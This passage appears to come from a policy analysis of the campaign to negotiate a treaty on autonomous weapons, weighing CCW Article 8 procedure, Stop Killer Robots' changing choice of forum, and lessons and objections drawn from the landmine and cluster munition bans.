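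Those 70 parties backed negotiations but have not said that they would vote for an Article 8 conference. Many probably had in mind a mandate that everyone would accept. If France and Germany, which did not insist on a fully binding text in November 2026, and four others withheld their support, the total would be 64, one short of the number needed. However, most of the 98 states that the campaign counted in favour of a binding instrument that month were presumably parties. There may well be enough votes, but nobody will know until a government sends the Secretary-General a written proposal.

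The convention's rules for adopting a protocol at such a conference are less helpful. Under Article 8, the conference may agree on new protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", so states outside the CCW would have an equal part. But protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", which a UN conference adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that any new protocol requires consensus, which would again let a single state block it at the last step.

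Supporters could reply that "in the same manner" only means adoption by an international conference under its own rules of procedure. The general law of treaties supports this reading, since its default rule for adopting a text at an international conference is a two-thirds vote. Both readings seem defensible. The delegates would have to settle the question when they adopted their rules, which could easily take up the first days of the conference. Opponents might also say that autonomy is a feature many weapons share, not a category of weapon.

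A majority can call the conference, but it is unclear whether it could adopt a protocol there. The threat of a vote might still be useful, as it may have been in Oslo in 1997. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, and would enter into force once twenty had done so. But a state outside the CCW would have to join it before becoming a party to the protocol, which makes this route less attractive to the countries van Rooijen wants to include.

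### How the campaign's position moved

Stop Killer Robots has changed which forum it emphasizes several times. In June 2019 Mary Wareham told CCW delegates on the campaign's behalf that they had to negotiate a protocol if they wanted to keep the issue. Otherwise, willing states would "move down another path to achieve this goal together with our Campaign" (Human Rights Watch, *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). By that November the campaign was listening for plans outside the CCW and called further work on guiding principles "a form of diplomatic treading water" (Human Rights Watch 2019).

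In December 2021 the campaign wrote that if the Review Conference failed, states would have to consider "an alternative pathway" like those taken on landmines and cluster munitions. UNA-UK, a member of the campaign, republished the text. The conference did fail, and in a press release that UNA-UK published as *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, the campaign spoke of new hope for treaty negotiations in 2022. In the same press release Richard Moyes, then the campaign's coordinator, asked the majority to lead but did not name a forum. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International was more direct after one of the failed rounds, and called for committed states to lead "an external process".

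No government opened negotiations in 2022. Stop Killer Robots put its effort into regional conferences and then into the UN General Assembly, and by May 2025 it sounded close to giving up on the CCW talks in Geneva. In *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), it praised states for moving the issue beyond the CCW into the wider arena "where it belongs". It asked them to meet again under the Assembly and to prepare a resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. Van Rooijen used milder language a month later, with the phrase "in tandem".

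The Assembly did not do what the campaign had asked, while support inside the CCW kept growing. In November 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* described the goal of a treaty as "ultimately more important than the forum". The August 2026 briefing took the same position. It said states should first seek a mandate for a CCW protocol and, if consensus failed, consider Article 8. If some states would not join, those that "still value international law" should go ahead without them. This would allow a standalone process, but the briefing does not call for one.

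The change is understandable. Brazil's statement had the support of 39 CCW parties in September 2025 and 70 a year later, so a result in Geneva had started to look possible, and no government had offered anything better. The conclusion often attributed to the campaign, that willing states should negotiate elsewhere, fits its 2021 position better than its position just before the Review Conference. Human Rights Watch has argued more consistently for negotiating outside the CCW.

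The latest calls for talks outside the CCW came from outside government, from Herlofson just before the Review Conference and from Max Tegmark just after it. The talks would still need a host.

### Duplication, damage to the CCW and the cost to small states

Britain has worked to keep the issue in Geneva. It led a joint statement at UN discussions in New York. Article 36, a British disarmament group and a member of the campaign, says in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the statement's real purpose was to stop states from taking the issue anywhere else. This is an opponent's reading of the government's motives. Still, the worry about duplication is reasonable. Two sets of negotiators could define autonomous weapons differently, and a government that disliked the stricter text could cite the weaker one.

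In 2011, the CCW considered a weaker protocol on cluster munitions, but the 2008 treaty was already in place and its supporters blocked the protocol. Negotiating in a second forum is therefore risky mainly when the weaker text comes first. States that waited until 2028 and accepted voluntary guidelines would find it harder to persuade others that a treaty was still needed.

Stop Killer Robots itself worries about weakening the CCW. It noted that the parties struggled to find a chair for their annual meeting in November 2025, and that the meeting was reduced to half an hour of administrative decisions. It called efforts to erode the convention "extremely troubling". If the most committed states moved their diplomats to another process, the CCW could decline further. But the CCW survived the landmine treaty, and its parties went on to agree the 2003 protocol. Russia also did more harm to the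 CCW by blocking the agenda in November 2026 than Norway did by inviting states to Oslo in 2007.

An Article 8 conference would avoid a formal break with the CCW, but outvoting Russia and the United States there could damage the CCW more than a separate treaty would, because both might stop cooperating on the protocols they already belong to. This is speculative, but it may help explain why governments with a likely majority have not tried it.

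A second set of talks means more flights, more documents and more days away for the one or two officials who cover disarmament in a small foreign ministry. Talks in the General Assembly would be the cheapest for many of these ministries to attend, because nearly every UN member has a mission in New York and some have none in Geneva. Conferences that move from capital to capital cost the most, unless the host pays for delegates to come, as Norway did for cluster munitions. A sponsor that wanted the countries van Rooijen has in mind to take part would have to budget for their travel from the start.

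## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

The United States and Russia would be unlikely to sign, even if a sponsor paid for every delegate's flight. Critics of using the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models have raised this objection since the cluster munition talks began. They also argue that autonomous weapons are too different from landmines for the same method to work. More recently, some members of the two treaties have started to leave.

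### A treaty without the major powers

In 2006 Australia's delegate argued against the Oslo process because the major producers and users were absent from it. The argument is at least as strong for autonomous weapons, because the states likely to stay out are among those building them. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the states set to oppose binding rules. China has hinted that it might accept a ban on using these weapons, though not on developing them.

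Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the CCW is the right place to discuss them. The United States wants non-binding guidelines, but its general attitude toward international law is less favorable than that position suggests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords" in a speech the weekend before the Review Conference.

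Campaigners reply that a ban makes a weapon disreputable, so governments outside the treaty also stop making, selling or using it. NPR gives the example of the United States, which never ratified the Ottawa Convention but over time stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stockpile.

Production and trade figures for landmines give this reply some support. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists only 12 countries outside the treaty that make the mines or have not ruled out doing so. Four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) seem to be active producers. China is on the list, but the United States and Israel are not. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the treaty with "the virtual end to transfers of these weapons". He also cited the destruction of more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but those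 belonged to the treaty's members, so their destruction is not evidence that the treaty influenced countries outside it.

States outside the landmine treaty have shown restraint, but it is hard to tell how much of it the treaty caused. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The international campaign began in the same year, so public pressure may have produced both the American policy and the treaty.

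The restraint has also weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively there. In November and December 2024 the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, apparently abandoning its 1992 policy. Myanmar's army has used more mines in the past two years, and Iran has advertised them for export. In 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor (2024).

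The evidence on cluster munitions is less favourable to the campaigners. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's yearly monitoring report, lists 18 countries that produce the weapons or reserve the right to. None is a party to the convention, and nine showed signs of new production in the latest reporting period. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States.

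Brazil is one of the 18, although it has led the push for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A government's support for one humanitarian treaty evidently doesn't predict what it will do when a ban affects its own arms industry.

Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them party to the cluster munition treaty, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). The United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). In August 2026 the United States told Congress of plans for nearly 50,000 more of these munitions, made in America and coming from Turkey. North Korea appears to have supplied them to Russia.

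By contrast, there has been no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since states adopted it in 2008. Forty-two parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The ban also has some sympathy among states that have not joined, 25 of which voted for the General Assembly's resolution supporting the convention in December 2025. The United States voted against it for the first time, joining Russia.

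Stigma seems to restrain governments outside the treaties mainly when they have little need for the weapons. Such governments were willing to stop making or exporting them, but some went back to the weapons when they or a partner had a large war to fight. So most of the objection stands. A treaty on autonomous weapons could change what its members do, but it would probably have little influence on how Russian or American forces fight a major war.

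The objectors' preferred forum also has this weakness. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and voluntary guidelines are not binding. The realistic alternative to a strong treaty without the major powers is whatever those powers would accept, and in November 2026 Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate".

A treaty can also hinder countries that haven't joined by binding the countries they rely on. The plan for the 50,000 cluster munitions involves Bulgarian companies, and Bulgaria belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids members to transfer these weapons or help others do so. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty could likewise refuse to supply parts or host tests. The effect would depend on which countries joined.

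### Whether autonomous weapons resemble landmines

In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer published a systematic comparison of the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They looked at how campaigners described each weapon, who supported each campaign, and which institution it worked through. In their view, Stop Killer Robots was copying a method that had worked for a different kind of weapon.

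| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Recognisable, with a characteristic injury | Recognisable, with a characteristic injury | A function that almost any weapon could have |
| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Harm to civilians and soldiers alike | Lack of human control, not yet a settled legal test |
| Evidence of harm | Medical studies, before widespread use | Hospital data and photographs of victims | No comparable data or images |
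| Leading governments | Sweden and France, later the United States | Canada, Belgium and others | About 30 supporters, without a clear leader |
| Institution | CCW, by consensus | Conferences outside the CCW | CCW, still in discussion |

The ban on blinding lasers shows that campaigners can win inside the CCW and without a large number of victims. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments privately instead of shaming them. The United States first opposed a ban, then adopted a policy of not using the weapons and became a leading supporter. The 1995 protocol covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, the narrower version that the United States and Britain wanted. Consensus was possible because the United States, the strongest military power, had decided it could do without the weapon, but it has made no such decision about autonomous weapons.

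Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since better software might eventually make it false. They thought a more persuasive argument was that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. They proposed a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over any weapon, rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

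They also advised against leaving the CCW. Moving to another forum would require a government willing to lead and a large group of states, including influential ones, and the campaign had neither in 2020. They suggested challenging the consensus rule from inside and pressing for a majority vote, which the convention does not clearly forbid.

Part of this is now out of date. Rosert and Sauer cited a theory that a new norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of all states support it, and support for a binding instrument is now well past that level. By 2019, the campaign had also begun to include a duty of human control in its proposals. But still no government is leading the effort, and no state forced a vote on a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference.

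#### Deciding what to prohibit

Definition remains a problem because a treaty can describe a landmine as an object, while autonomy is something a weapon does. A drone may select its own targets in one attack and follow an operator's choice in the next, and a software update could give this ability to a drone that lacked it. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it finds a target, already selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Some close-range missile defences have worked in a similar way for decades. A ban on all weapons that do this would take away defences that navies rely on.

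Supporters of the two-part treaty reply that it would ban only some autonomous weapons. The version that the ICRC proposed in 2021 would prohibit those that are too unpredictable and those designed or used to target people. It would regulate the rest by limiting the types of target and where and for how long the weapons could operate, and by requiring human supervision. A ship could keep its missile defences, but a drone programmed to hunt people would be illegal.

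The cluster munition treaty's exemption for newer designs shows that negotiators can draw this kind of line. Among other conditions, a munition must have fewer than ten bomblets, and each one must weigh more than four kilograms and be designed to detect and engage a single target. (So this precedent for restricting autonomous weapons makes an exception for bomblets that find their own targets.)

A test for adequate human control is harder to write than one based on the number and weight of bomblets, because control depends on what operators know, how much time they have and whether they can stop an attack. The two-part design makes the problem of definition manageable, but delegates would still have to agree on a test for control.

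A treaty that allowed many autonomous weapons under conditions would also make it harder to shame a government simply for having them, because stigma, as Rosert and Sauer point out, depends on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Campaigners would lose some of the influence that they say the earlier bans have had on governments that did not join.

#### Checking compliance

Verification may be the most serious practical difference. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and a government could change the software after an inspection. But the Ottawa Convention has no standing inspectorate. It relies mostly on reports by governments, backed up by campaigners who compile evidence of mines in the ground, stocks destroyed and people injured. The Convention on Cluster Munitions also requires yearly updates, but only about half its parties regularly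 submit them.

Monitoring of that kind would work less well for autonomous weapons. The explosion looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target, and the evidence is in records that the attacker keeps. A treaty could require states to keep those records and review weapons before using them. Investigators could then ask for the documentation, but they would still depend on the government to hand it over. Even a record-keeping requirement would meet resistance, judging by the removal of traceability from the September 2026 text.

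#### Military value and the missing victims

Landmine campaigners could argue that armies would lose little by giving up the weapon. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, says in the United Nations' *Mines Don't Choose Their Victims* that the treaty rested on the premise of "very limited military utility". Few people would say this about autonomous weapons. These weapons need fewer personnel, can keep working when an enemy jams the link to the operator, and can react faster than a person. Regulation would let states keep some of these advantages, but a rule requiring a human to approve each target would remove much of the benefit of speed, so the states with the most advanced systems would have the most to lose.

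The claim that autonomous weapons have no victims yet has become weaker since 2020. In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that the weapons used against retreating forces in 2020 included drones and other systems that could attack without a data link to an operator.

The panel did not establish that any of them had killed someone while operating autonomously. Accounts of more recent wars still differ on whether drones have struck without human control.

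Critics can therefore no longer accuse campaigners of worrying only about the distant future, but campaigners still lack the kind of evidence that helped ban landmines. Branislav Kapetanović could tell the delegates in Dublin which weapon had taken his limbs. Ukrainian civilians have told reporters that drones "hunted" them on the way to the shops, but they usually cannot know whether a pilot was watching.

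### States leaving the model treaties

The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the Ottawa Convention took effect on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five states are on or near Russia's border, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

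Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, also because of the threat from Russia. According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), no state had left a humanitarian disarmament convention before. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, but Lithuania still left the landmine treaty as well.

Ukraine instead notified the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention for the duration of the war. Withdrawing would not have freed it, because a state in an armed conflict when its six-month notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty, while the United Nations' *Any weakening of the Ottawa Convention to ban landmines* describes suspension more mildly as "a step not foreseen". In 2025 Landmine Monitor reported growing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and a year later it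 found that Ukraine had been using them.

Ukraine's suspension seems more damaging than the five withdrawals. Estonia and Finland gave notice and left by the procedure in the treaty. Ukraine is still a member but says the rules do not apply during the war, when they matter most. If other governments accepted this argument, they could join a ban in peacetime and suspend it when fighting started.

Gabelnick replies that the withdrawals are a military mistake as well as a humanitarian one. Mines restrict the movement of the army that lays them, she says, and a well-equipped enemy can get through a minefield quickly. She adds that newer technologies can protect borders without mines, and warns that governments will find it easier to abandon other bans if this one fails. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged governments to condemn the withdrawals and reject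 any attempt at suspension.

Her military argument may be right, but it does not really answer the objection. Five governments with access to professional military advice disagreed with her and left, which shows that states can leave a ban when a threat makes the weapon look useful again, whether or not it is.

The membership figures are a better reply. The Ottawa Convention had 166 parties in December 2025 and has 162 now, because the five left and Lebanon joined. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined earlier in 2025. Lebanon is the most interesting of the three because it joined despite recent fighting on its territory. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 parties, including Vanuatu, which joined in September 2025. Another 12 states have signed but not ratified it, which is why Human Rights Watch sometimes gives the total as 124. So far the withdrawals have all come from one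 region.

Casualties have risen, but the withdrawals from the landmine treaty cannot explain the latest figures. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024 and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives the totals as 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured; whether the others survived is apparently unknown. The first withdrawals took effect only in the last week of 2025. About half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. Many of the casualties in Syria were people returning home to areas that were already contaminated.

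Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, which is not a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These casualties are a reason for more states to join the two treaties, but they also show how much harm continues when the states doing the fighting have not joined.

The withdrawals suggest that states expecting to be attacked might also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such states may value these weapons even more than mines, especially if they have fewer soldiers than their neighbour. Rules that let them keep defensive systems would give them less reason to leave, but they might still not join. Four of the five states that left the Ottawa Convention had already abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.
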